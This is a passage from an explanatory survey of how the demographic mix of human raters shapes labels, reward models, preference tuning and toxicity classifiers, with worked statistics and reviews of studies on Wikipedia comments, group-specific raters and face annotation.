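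The unusual result for China shows how hard it can be to separate differences between countries from differences in who was recruited. Chinese raters gave the lowest offensiveness scores of any country, averaging below 0.6, while Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2. More than two-thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50 years old, compared with less than half in every other country. Davani and colleagues say the result may reflect Chinese norms about language or be an artifact of that particular group of raters. Leaving China out did not remove the differences between regions.

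Platforms and pay also affect who takes part. DIVE's raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and received $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average. Hettiachchi and colleagues accepted only Mechanical Turk workers who had completed over 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate above 95%. This rule favours workers who are good at giving the people who post tasks what they want, so it may hide differences of opinion. When pay varies by country, as it did for the Indian and American workers who described portraits, it is another possible cause of differences between countries.

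Differences in attention can also look like differences in norms. A rater who clicks "safe" every time to finish quickly looks like a rater with very tolerant norms. Researchers usually remove such raters, but this can remove more people from one group than from another. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of their 123 original raters for reasons such as suspicious speed or giving every conversation the same label. According to their counts before and after, they excluded 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women. If careless raters mostly choose "safe", keeping them would have made men look more tolerant than they are. But removing them could make men look less tolerant than they are, because it might also exclude men who sincerely think every conversation is safe.

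A developer who only wants to predict the labels a particular crowd will produce may not need to know why its groups differ. If women on Prolific reject more pictures than men on Prolific, hiring more women there will change the ratings whatever the reason. The reason matters when someone claims that the ratings represent women in general, or tries to get the same result on another platform.

### How many raters it takes to rule out chance

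Suppose researchers want to know whether two groups differ in how often they accept the label "good-looking" in hiring, and the true rates are 50% and 60%. They use the usual 5% significance level, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If each rater gives one yes-or-no answer, the number of raters they need in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

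The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The square brackets contain the variances of the two groups' answers, and the last term is the square of the gap. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the researchers need about 390 people per group, or 780 in all. Because the gap is squared, halving it to five points roughly quadruples the number needed, to about 1,560 per group. Detecting a 20-point gap takes only about 90 people per group.

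A study with 50 people per group would detect the ten-point gap only about one time in six. With so few people, an observed gap must reach almost 20 points to be significant, so the study would exaggerate the gap whenever it detected one. Small studies that report striking differences between groups therefore deserve some suspicion, especially if the researchers compared many groups and described only the significant results.

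It is tempting to make up the numbers by asking each person for more judgments. That helps much less than it seems to, because a person who is strict about one item tends to be strict about others. If *m* is the number of judgments per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two judgments by the same person, each rater is worth about

*m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent judgments when the aim is to estimate a group's average. In Davani and colleagues' analysis, individual differences explained 39.5% of the variance in ratings, which suggests a correlation of about 0.4. At that value, someone who rates 35 comments is worth 2.4 independent judgments, and someone who rates 350 is worth 2.5. No number of further ratings would raise this above 2.5, because they only measure the same person's strictness more precisely.

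The same reasoning applies to DICES, which has 36,400 verdicts but only 13 to 25 people in each ethnic group. The 25 white raters gave 8,750 verdicts, but if the correlation was also about 0.4, these carry only about as much information as 62 independent ones. A comparison between two groups of that size could reliably detect a gap of roughly 25 percentage points, but would usually miss a gap of 10. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take about 155 raters per group, even if each person judged hundreds of conversations. The small groups may explain why Latino raters were the most cohesive group on one measure of agreement and white raters were on two others.

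DIVE's estimates are more precise because it has more people. On the same rough assumption, its gender and ethnicity gaps in personal harm would be about three standard errors from zero, so they are probably real. The age gap would be well within the noise. The gaps in harm to others would be only a little over one standard error from zero, so we can't be sure they are real.

Researchers can deal with repeated ratings by averaging each person's answers first, as Sap and colleagues did in their first study, or by using a statistical model that gives each rater their own level of strictness. Repeated ratings also help when researchers compare answers from the same person. If the same raters judge a label for both hiring and dating, their general strictness affects both answers and mostly cancels out when the answers are compared. A study like the one on image taggers therefore needs far fewer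 people to establish an effect of scenario than an effect of country or gender.

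## How does a mixed crowd's feedback become one rule?

An image tagger either returns "good-looking" or it doesn't, even when its raters are closely split. Whether a modest difference between two groups of raters changes the result depends on how the developer combines their judgments.

### Votes and averages

Suppose that 80% of raters in group A reject the tag in hiring and 30% of raters in group B do, a much larger gap than most of those that researchers have measured. If group A supplies a share *p* of the judgments, the crowd's rejection rate is

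*q* = 0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*

A developer who averages the judgments uses *q* as the label. Every ten-point increase in group A's share then raises the label by five points, whatever the starting mix. A developer who takes a majority vote instead gets a yes or a no. With a very large crowd, that label stays the same until *q* passes one half, which happens at *p* = 0.4. Raising group A's share from 35% to 45% therefore reverses the label, and raising it further to 100% has no additional effect.

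With the usual three to five raters per item, chance also plays a part. If a developer draws five raters at random from the crowd, the chance that at least three of them reject the tag is

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

This comes to about 32% when group A supplies a fifth of the judgments and 84% when it supplies four-fifths. With 101 raters per item, the figures would be about 2% and almost 100%. Small panels therefore make the switch at *p* = 0.4 gradual, and a change in the crowd changes how many similar items get a "reject" label.

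The crowd's make-up matters most for items near the threshold. With panels of five, raising the rejection rate from 45% to 55% makes a "reject" label 19 percentage points more likely, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds less than three points. If the two groups reject a tag at the same rate, *p* drops out of the formula and the mix doesn't affect that label. In a large crowd, changing the mix of two groups that differ by ten points can reverse a majority only when both are within ten points of an even split. Since most measured gaps between demographic groups are small, a new crowd would probably leave most majority labels unchanged unless the dataset is mostly borderline cases.

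### From comparisons to rewards

Preference tuning starts from comparisons instead. Take again the two drafts of a recruiter's summary, with and without a remark about the applicant's looks, and suppose that 80% of group A and 30% of group B prefer the draft without it. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the version described earlier in which the gap between two scores stands for the log odds of a preference. Written as a probability, it is

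P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of ln(1 + e^−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))) over all the comparisons. When there is only one pair and a share *q* of raters chose X, the sum is smallest when the model's probability that a rater chooses X equals *q*, so the gap in scores is ln [ *q* / (1 − *q*) ].

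The draft without the remark scores about 0.41 lower than the other draft when *p* = 0.2 and 0.85 higher when *p* = 0.8. The gap changes sign at *p* = 0.4, where the majority switches, but its size also depends on how lopsided the crowd's opinion is.

Some of that information can disappear when the language model learns from the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the result of ideal tuning: the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the tuning. Suppose the original model wrote the two drafts equally often. With β = 1, the tuned model would leave out the remark 40% of the time after learning from the first crowd and 70% after learning from the second, matching the raters' shares. With β = 5, the figures would be 12% and 99%,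 so strong tuning can turn a moderate difference between crowds into nearly opposite behaviour.

Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model, as Halpern and colleagues point out. A 3–2 vote then counts the same as a 5–0 vote. If panels of five judged many pairs like this one, the gaps in score would grow from −0.41 and +0.85 to about −0.77 and +1.64.

### A few people can supply most of the judgments

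The share *p* counts judgments, and some raters supply far more of them than others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic collected comparisons of chatbot answers. When they identified their most prolific Mechanical Turk workers, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers then chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations were. The pool changed during the project, so the figure may not match the final dataset exactly. Kirk and colleagues mention another project in which five people supplied half of the feedback, and they found that most of the studies they surveyed used fewer than 100 people.

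With so few people, the mix depends partly on luck. Suppose a developer recruits 100 raters, about half from each group, and 20 of them supply 80% of the judgments. Even if group membership is unrelated to how much people work, there is a 13% chance that seven or fewer of those 20 belong to group A. If the other 80 raters split evenly, group A then supplies at most 38% of the judgments, and raters accept "good-looking" in hiring in most of the judgments. If everyone had contributed equally, raters would have rejected it in 55% of them.

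### More than two answers

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. The rater's group is usually hidden context, because developers pool the comparisons anonymously. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting method. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another of the candidate answers.

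With two drafts, this is the same as majority vote, but a third can change the result. Suppose the chatbot also writes a draft so terse that it is nearly useless. Sixty percent of the raters like the remark about looks and rank the drafts remark, plain, terse. The other 40% rank them plain, terse, remark.

| Draft | Share preferring it to each of the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| With the remark | 60% (to plain), 60% (to terse) | 60% |
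| Plain | 40% (to remark), 100% (to terse) | 70% |
| Terse | 40% (to remark), 0% (to plain) | 20% |

The plain draft has the highest Borda count, although 60% of raters prefer the draft with the remark to it. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the plain draft's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than that of the draft with the remark. Without the terse draft, the plain draft would score 0.41 lower than the draft with the remark.

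Adding the terse draft also changes how much the crowd has to shift before the outcome changes. With two drafts, the remark wins once its supporters pass half of the crowd, but with three they need more than two-thirds. Adding a near-copy of the terse draft would raise the threshold to three-quarters. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could plausibly happen. Whether a new crowd changes the learned rule can therefore depend on which drafts the model wrote.

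A different rule would give a different winner from the same raters. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) also illustrates this general point. Halpern and colleagues explain that taking majority votes before fitting the scores produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Under that rule, the draft with the remark comes first. Borda tends to rank widely acceptable answers above divisive ones, and critics complain that this rewards blandness. For a norm about hiring, a developer may want blandness, since the plain draft is nobody's last choice.

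Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like the remark all claimed to prefer the terse draft to the plain one, the plain draft's count would drop to 40% and the remark would win. An organised group of users rating a chatbot they rely on might do this, though crowdworkers with no stake in the outcome probably wouldn't bother.

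### A pair that nobody disputes

The Borda result assumes that training can give every answer any score, but a real reward model has to calculate scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and each rater's ranking also follows from such a sum. They tested it against two requirements from the theory of voting:

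- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers X to Y, X must rank above Y.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to produce that ranking, it must do so.

The Bradley–Terry model fails both, and so do methods that replace its loss with any from a wide class. The counterexample to Pareto optimality uses answers with two numerical features. Three answers are far apart, at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. Group A scores an answer by the sum of its features, and group B by the negative of its first feature, so the groups rank the three answers in opposite orders. But both groups prefer a near-copy at, for example, (−0.01, 0.02) to the original at (0, 0), because each scores it 0.01 higher.

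If group A is larger, the fitted weights are positive for the first feature and close to zero for the second. The near-copy then scores lower than the original, even though everyone prefers the near-copy. This happens because the large differences between the three main answers mostly determine the weights, while the tiny difference between the near-copy and the original hardly affects the loss.

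This is an exception to the rule that the mix makes no difference where groups agree. If group B is larger, the first weight changes sign, and the model ranks the near-copy above the original, as everyone wants. The mix affects this pair because the same weights also determine how the model ranks pairs on which the groups disagree.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Ge and colleagues note that earlier work found no violation of Pareto optimality when scores are unrestricted, but in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that the failure can persist with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They also proved that a linear model can satisfy Pareto optimality under idealised conditions, in which the compared answers differ equally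 often in every direction and always by the same amount. Changing which answers are compared is therefore a possible remedy, although majority consistency can still fail.

Hollender and Kraiczy add that a large group of raters will rarely be unanimous, so Pareto optimality seems more relevant when a developer combines a few written principles than when it polls a crowd. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements, but it works quite differently from ordinary reward training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that produces fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

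### How strongly people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority avoids a small annoyance, but low-income students miss information they need to afford college. A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Anthropic's interface did let workers rate the strength of their preferences, but the researchers used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

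This loss of information does no harm if people's deviations from the average opinion behave like independent random noise that is the same for every answer, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Opinions about the Pell Grant break this condition because they vary much more than opinions about most answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

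Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They assume that each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer and compares answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit it delivers, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

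(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Here β measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more (a different β sets the strength of tuning). As β rises from 1 to 5, someone facing the largest possible difference in benefit goes from picking the better answer 73% of the time to 99%, but the bound worsens from 1.08 to about 2.5. It worsens because more reliable choices reveal less about how much people care. At β = 5, someone who cares a fair amount chooses almost as consistently as someone who cares enormously.

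The proof relies on a minority with intense preferences. Suppose β = 5 and 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the data don't reveal that one answer is special, even though its average benefit is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08. If each person made several comparisons and the data recorded who made them, a developer might detect the minority from the pattern of choices, but pooling the comparisons anonymously removes that pattern.

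For large β, reward-model training has a distortion of at least about β, twice the minimum, and in some cases the distortion grows exponentially when the tuned model has to stay close to the original. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. Instead of using scores, it looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. These results describe worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit a typical chatbot loses. A good average also doesn't protect every group. In the example with three drafts, Nash learning would choose the one with the remark, which is what the 60% want.

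### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on soft labels, which record the share of raters who gave each answer. A tag that 40% of raters reject gets the label 0.4, whereas a majority vote would record it as accepted. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) reports that recent studies have added soft labels to methods that tune a language model directly on preferences. The main drawback is that soft labels need many raters per item. With only five, the observed share will typically miss the crowd's true rate by about 20 percentage points when opinion is fairly even. Soft labels also depend on the mix of raters and don't show who objected. Someone must also choose a cut-off, because the tagger has to either return the tag or not.

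Some methods treat disagreement as error. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume each comparison has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical device, not as the one correct answer. They estimate how reliably each rater reports it and give disputed pairs less weight in training. The method makes sense when raters differ in care or expertise. On a contested norm, though, it would probably rate members of an outnumbered group as less reliable simply because they often disagree with the majority, so the crowd's composition would matter more.

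Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. They tested it on Anthropic's data, half of which came from raters judging helpfulness and half from raters judging harmlessness. The model had no information about which half a rating came from. In one of two versions of the method, the model attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the combined data, compared with 11% and 23% when trained on each half alone.

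They then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so that an answer does well only if hardly anyone would hate it. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 25% of cases. In the better version, this fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

The disagreement in that experiment came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can detect disagreement between groups of people. If it can, scoring by the bottom 1% would almost give every group in the crowd a veto. A group's objections could count fully once it supplied a little over 1% of the judgments, and further increases in its share would matter much less. The resulting chatbot would probably be very cautious.

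A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can instead try to satisfy the worst-off group as well as possible. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, among the alternatives for people with diverse preferences. In the hiring example, keeping the tag satisfies 20% of group A and 70% of group B, while removing it satisfies 80% of group A and 30% of group B. This method favors removing the tag, whatever the groups' sizes, because 30% of the worst-off group is then satisfied rather than 20%.

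That independence from *p* can greatly reduce overall satisfaction. If group A is only 5% of the crowd, removing the tag lowers satisfaction from about 68% to 33%. The result also depends on which groups the developer names, since splitting the crowd by age instead of country could produce a different worst-off group.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this trade-off by letting the model give different answers to different groups. Their method's worst-case guarantee for each named group is nearly as good as the one Nash learning gives the whole population, even when the groups overlap. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group would have benefited 8% more from its best single choice than it did from their method. For Nash learning, the figure was 28%.

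The developer must know people's groups both in training and in use, and needs about ten times as many users in total to reach the same precision for a group that makes up 5% of users as for one that makes up half. The method also suits coffee better than hiring. Someone who gets a coffee they like is usually the only person affected, but a recruiter who gets the tags that recruiters like her prefer uses them to judge applicants. If each group of recruiters got its own norm, applicants would be subject to whichever norm their recruiter holds.

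## Do classifiers trained on different crowds decide differently?

A classifier learns patterns that hold across thousands of items, so scattered disagreements between two crowds tend to have little effect on what it learns, while a small but consistent difference can affect it. Since 2017, several teams have trained classifiers, mostly filters for abusive comments, on different crowds' labels and compared the results. They usually found some difference between the classifiers, but it's much less clear that the crowds' norms caused it.

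### Same comments, different raters

In a clean experiment, every group of raters would judge the same comments, with the same number of raters per comment and the same rule for combining their ratings. The researchers would train the same kind of model on each group's labels, then run all the classifiers on comments not used in training. They would also train several classifiers per group, each on a new draw of raters, because even two classifiers trained on labels from different women will differ on some comments. If classifiers trained on men's and women's labels differed on 8% of comments, and two trained on different women's labels differed on 7%, gender would account for only about one percentage point.

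Most studies report accuracy instead, which requires treating some crowd's labels as correct. Suppose crowd A rejects 40 of 100 tags for use in hiring, crowd B rejects only 30 of those 40, and each crowd's classifier reproduces its labels perfectly. Each classifier then scores 100% on its own crowd's labels and 90% on the other's. Testing both on a mixed crowd's labels provides a common standard, but someone still has to choose the mix.

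Testing every classifier on every crowd's labels is more informative. If each classifier outperforms the others on its own crowd's labels, the crowds have probably taught them different norms. If one classifier outperforms the others on every crowd's labels, its training data may simply have been larger or more consistent.

### Wikipedia comments

In *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), Binns, Veale and colleagues used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten crowdworkers. For every comment with raters of both sexes, they drew ten ratings at random from the men, ten from the women and ten from a balanced mix, and averaged each set of ten. They repeated this to get ten training sets of each kind. Their classifiers were simple by current standards and relied on counts of single words and word pairs.

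When tested against men's labels, classifiers trained on men's labels detected 46% of toxic comments and those trained on women's labels detected 47%. When tested against women's labels, the figures were 42% and 43%. The detection rate therefore changed by one percentage point with the training labels and by four with the test labels. Accuracy on non-toxic comments hardly varied. Binns and colleagues describe the four-point gap as more false positives for women, but their figures suggest that the classifiers instead missed more of the comments that women considered toxic.

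The training crowd's small effect is unsurprising, because women's toxicity ratings were on average only 0.043 points lower than men's. More strangely, the classifiers trained on mixed labels detected more toxic comments than those trained on men's or women's labels alone, on all three sets of test labels. Norms don't explain this well, because a mixed crowd's norms should fall between the men's and the women's. Noise might explain it, because when a comment had only a few female raters, ten random draws must have repeated the same people's ratings, whereas draws from both sexes would have covered more people.

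Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) ran the best-controlled of these experiments, reported in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*. They used Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled for personal attacks, and kept only those with at least six raters from each group being compared. This left between 2,547 comments (for first language) and 8,478 (for age). They trained 20 classifiers per group, each on labels from a new random draw of six raters per comment. The table shows the classifiers' average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are lower when a classifier misses attacks or raises false alarms.

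| Groups (A / B) | A's labels: trained on A | A's labels: trained on B | B's labels: trained on A | B's labels: trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 85.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Native / non-native English speakers | 81.4 | 76.8 | 81.8 | 78.6 |
| Over 30 / under 30 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| High school or less / more education | 88.5 | 83.9 | 86.1 | 83.0 |

Gender was the only characteristic for which each group's classifiers did best on their own group's labels, and the advantage was 0.4 points. On a mixed test set, the difference between men's and women's classifiers was far from significant (p = 0.83). Al Kuwatly and colleagues contrast this with the gender difference in the 2017 study and suggest that the results differ because detecting toxicity is a different task from detecting personal attacks. But the 2017 classifiers differed by only about a point, so the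 two studies seem to agree fairly well.

For language, age and education, the differences on the mixed test set were significant, but in each case one group's classifiers predicted both groups' labels better. For example, classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' labels better than classifiers trained on non-native speakers' labels did. Both groups labelled the same comments with the same number of raters, so the amount of data can't be the reason. Consistency isn't a good explanation either, because the native speakers agreed with each other slightly less than the non-native speakers did.

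The native speakers' classifiers detected more attacks on every test set, with almost no loss of accuracy on harmless comments. Perhaps native speakers marked more comments as attacks, which would have given their classifiers more examples to learn from. If so, they may have had stricter norms or noticed insults that other people missed, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

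Age gives a better hint of a difference in norms. The over-30s' classifiers beat the younger group's by 3.7 points on the over-30s' labels but by only 0.5 on the younger group's, which suggests that part of what they learned was specific to older raters. It's hard to say how reliable this is, because the 20 classifiers for each group reused the same comments and drew on the same pool of raters. The small p-values show that the overall difference would survive retraining on this dataset, but a new crowd of over-30s might not produce it.

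### Raters from the groups under discussion

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, asked whether the people a comment is about should be the ones to judge it. They took 25,500 comments from news sites, of which a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Five raters from each of three pools of Americans labelled every comment. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. A contractor chose the people who did best on screening questions, which may have made the pools more alike than the groups they came from.

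The researchers then trained one classifier on each pool's labels, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. They tested the classifiers on three existing datasets. Each score below is the percentage of the time that a classifier rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50.

| Test set | Control pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
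| Artificial sentences | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| HateCheck | 74.6 | 79.2 | 70.9 |
| Civil Comments | 90.3 | 86.9 | 91.4 |

The LGBTQ pool's classifier came first on two test sets and last on the third. Goyal and colleagues use results like this to argue that researchers should ask which model is best "according *to whom*", since the people who labelled the test sets effectively decide which model wins. That seems right, but the researchers trained only one classifier per pool, so we can't tell how much retraining alone would have changed the scores.

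They also conclude that models trained on less data from selected raters can beat models trained on more data from ordinary ones. Their evidence is that the LGBTQ pool's classifier beat Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter trained on far more data, which scored 66.4 on HateCheck. However, the control pool's classifier also beat Perspective on HateCheck, by eight points, so the raters' identity can't be the whole reason.

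The scores for individual comments are more persuasive, because they show how a difference in norms might look in practice. One comment supported LGBT rights and objected to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The control classifier gave it a toxicity score of 0.52, and the LGBTQ classifier gave it 0.12. A comment listing American homicides by race got 0.18 from the control classifier and 0.39 from the African American one. A website that removed everything above 0.5 would keep or delete the first comment depending on who had labelled the training data. However, these are among the comments on which the classifiers differed most, so they don't show how often the choice of crowd would change the decision.

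Classifiers trained on ratings from one minority were not necessarily better at judging comments about another. The researchers tested how well each classifier avoided scoring harmless sentences about a group as more toxic than toxic sentences that didn't mention it. The LGBTQ pool's classifier did better than the control classifier for "queer" and "homosexual". The African American pool's classifier did better than the control for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer".

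Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, made a similar comparison with a much newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each of their 6,822 posts mentioned one of eight groups, such as Muslims, women or Latinos. Three members of that group and three outsiders in the United States rated how toxic the post would be to the group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. The researchers trained one version of the model on the members' labels, one on the outsiders' and one on a majority vote of both, then tested all three on 669 posts, counting the members' labels as correct.

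The classifier trained on members' labels was 75.2% accurate, compared with 72.3% for the one trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% for the one trained on the majority vote. It got 19 more posts right than the outsiders' version and two more than the majority-vote version. The lead of two is negligible. Whether the lead of 19 could be luck depends on how often the two versions disagreed. If they disagreed on about 15% of the posts, which is a guess, the lead would be about 1.9 standard errors, which would leave it unclear whether it was luck.

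The classifiers were also tested against the members' labels, so this result is to be expected whether the two crowds have different norms or the members' labels are simply better. Testing on the outsiders' labels would have helped to distinguish these explanations. There is some reason to favour the second. The researchers asked everyone whether a post would be toxic *to the targeted group*, and a Muslim rater presumably knows more about how Muslims would take a remark. In that case, the outsiders made more mistakes about other people's reactions but didn't necessarily hold different standards themselves.

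### When is it unfair to delete only one comment?

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied a more explicitly normative question, whether a moderator who deleted one of two similar comments but not the other would be acting unfairly. The comments in each pair were often toxic and mentioned different groups of people. The researchers paid a total of 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk and Prolific to judge 20 pairs each, drawn from 1,500 that had divided earlier raters. Everyone gave a personal opinion and also guessed what the average American would say.

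Raters' own answers varied with age, politics and education. Their guesses about the average American varied with these three traits and with race and LGBTQ+ identity. Gender had no significant effect on either. So a classifier had differences to learn, at least for some groups.

The contentious pairs alone were too hard for the classifiers to learn from, so the researchers added 6,902 pairs from an older dataset. Most of the older labels were guesses about the average American, so the classifiers learned to predict those guesses. Their results don't directly show whether training on a group's own opinions would matter. The guesses are still relevant, because expectations about other people are part of what makes something a social norm.

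Lerner and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on each group's labels, using 20 random divisions of the data into training and test sets. They scored each classifier by its average accuracy on the two possible answers, so that guessing gives 50%. The groups' classifiers differed significantly by gender, race and age on a test set with everyone's labels. But they generally didn't do best on their own group's labels:

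- Women's labels were slightly easier for the men's classifiers to predict (62.7% against 62.0%), and men's labels for the women's (60.7% against 59.8%). Both gaps are within the margin of error.
- The younger raters' classifiers beat the older raters' on both groups' labels, by 5.5 points on the younger group's and 3.8 on the older group's.
- The white raters' classifiers won on both sets too, by 8.4 points on white raters' labels and 2.8 on non-white raters' labels.
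- Classifiers trained on Democrats, Republicans and independents scored within two points of one another on every test set.

The characteristics that affected people's answers also differ somewhat from those that affected the classifiers. Politics changed the answers but made little difference to the classifiers, while gender made a significant difference to the classifiers without detectably changing the answers. If the classifiers had differed because of norms, the two sets of characteristics should have matched better.

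The groups' training sets differed in size and in which pairs they contained, so this experiment is less well controlled than the two on Wikipedia comments. More data doesn't automatically explain who won, however. The dataset had about 2,160 raters aged 38 or over and only about 440 younger ones, yet the younger group's classifiers did better. (Some people in the older dataset labelled many more pairs than others, so the number of raters is only a rough guide to the number of labels.)

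### Does a vote between group classifiers help?

A classifier trained on everyone's labels learns mostly from whichever groups supplied the most. Lerner and colleagues tried to correct this with an ensemble, in which each group's classifier got an equal vote on each answer, however many raters the group had. They compared the ensemble with a single classifier trained on all the labels, and checked both against the labels of 24 narrower groups, such as white female Democrats under 38.

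The ensemble was significantly more accurate than the single classifier for nine of the 24 groups and significantly less accurate for none. For the smallest group, non-white Republican women aged 38 or over, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 54.8%. But this group had only five raters, and 54.8% isn't much better than guessing. The ensemble also helped several of the largest groups, including white Democratic men aged 38 or over, who already had plenty of influence with 350 raters. Among the nine broader groups, accuracy rose for all except people under 38.

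These gains may come from combining classifiers rather than from representing groups equally. A vote between several imperfect classifiers is often more accurate than one classifier because their mistakes partly cancel out, and this would tend to help most groups at once. A fair test would compare this ensemble with one of the same size whose members each learned from a random set of raters. Orlikowski and colleagues' shuffled groups were a control of this kind. Without such a control, the results are decent evidence for using an ensemble but weak evidence for dividing it by demographics.

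*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a single model with components that specialise in demographic groups. It compares this model with alternatives that include jury learning, a method for choosing whose predicted judgments count.

### Labels for faces

*Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, by Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues, is closer in subject to an image tagger used in hiring than studies of comment filters are. The researchers recruited 98 people in 21 countries, with equal numbers of women and men and equal numbers from each of seven ethnicities. Each participant looked at 14 portraits from a set of 56 and rated, among other things, how high the income and status of the person pictured seemed. The researchers measured only these labels and trained no model.

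The raters' ethnicity had no significant overall effect on their income estimates (p = 0.49), but it did affect which portraits got the higher ones. This interaction between the rater's ethnicity and that of the person in the portrait was significant for income, status and competence. Two crowds could therefore give the same average label while ranking applicants differently, and a developer who compared only the averages would miss it. The rater's sex made no detectable difference. The study had 14 raters per ethnicity, too few to say much about any particular group, and Haliburton and colleagues deliberately didn't analyse which groups were biased in which direction.

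### Counting decisions instead of accuracy

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much two classifiers' decisions differ. In the experiment with Llama, the members' version made 166 errors on the test posts and the outsiders' version made 185. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, they disagreed about only 19 posts. If their errors didn't overlap at all, they disagreed about 351, and changing the crowd changed the filter's decision on more than half of the test posts. The accuracy figures that Suvarna and colleagues report are consistent with either case.

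Some measures also hide the simplest difference in norms, which is that one crowd is stricter than another. The measure that Goyal and colleagues used depends only on how a classifier ranks comments. If a strict crowd's classifier gave every comment a toxicity score 0.2 higher than a tolerant crowd's, the two would get the same result on that measure, but the strict crowd's classifier would delete far more comments at the same cut-off. Lerner and colleagues adjusted each classifier's cut-off to suit each group of test raters. This makes sense for comparing what the classifiers can predict, but it removes much of any difference in strictness before the comparison.

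Small experiments may also miss real effects because they have too little training data. Cai and Zafarani found that raters' demographic information tended to improve predictions more when the training set was larger. They attribute this to a model needing many examples to learn how a group's judgments depend on the text. A null result from a few thousand comments, like the one for gender in 2020, is therefore weak evidence about a filter trained on millions. However, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which fine-tuned large language models to predict individual raters' judgments, also reports no relevant association with the raters' background. Newer models therefore don't seem to have revealed large group differences that older ones missed.

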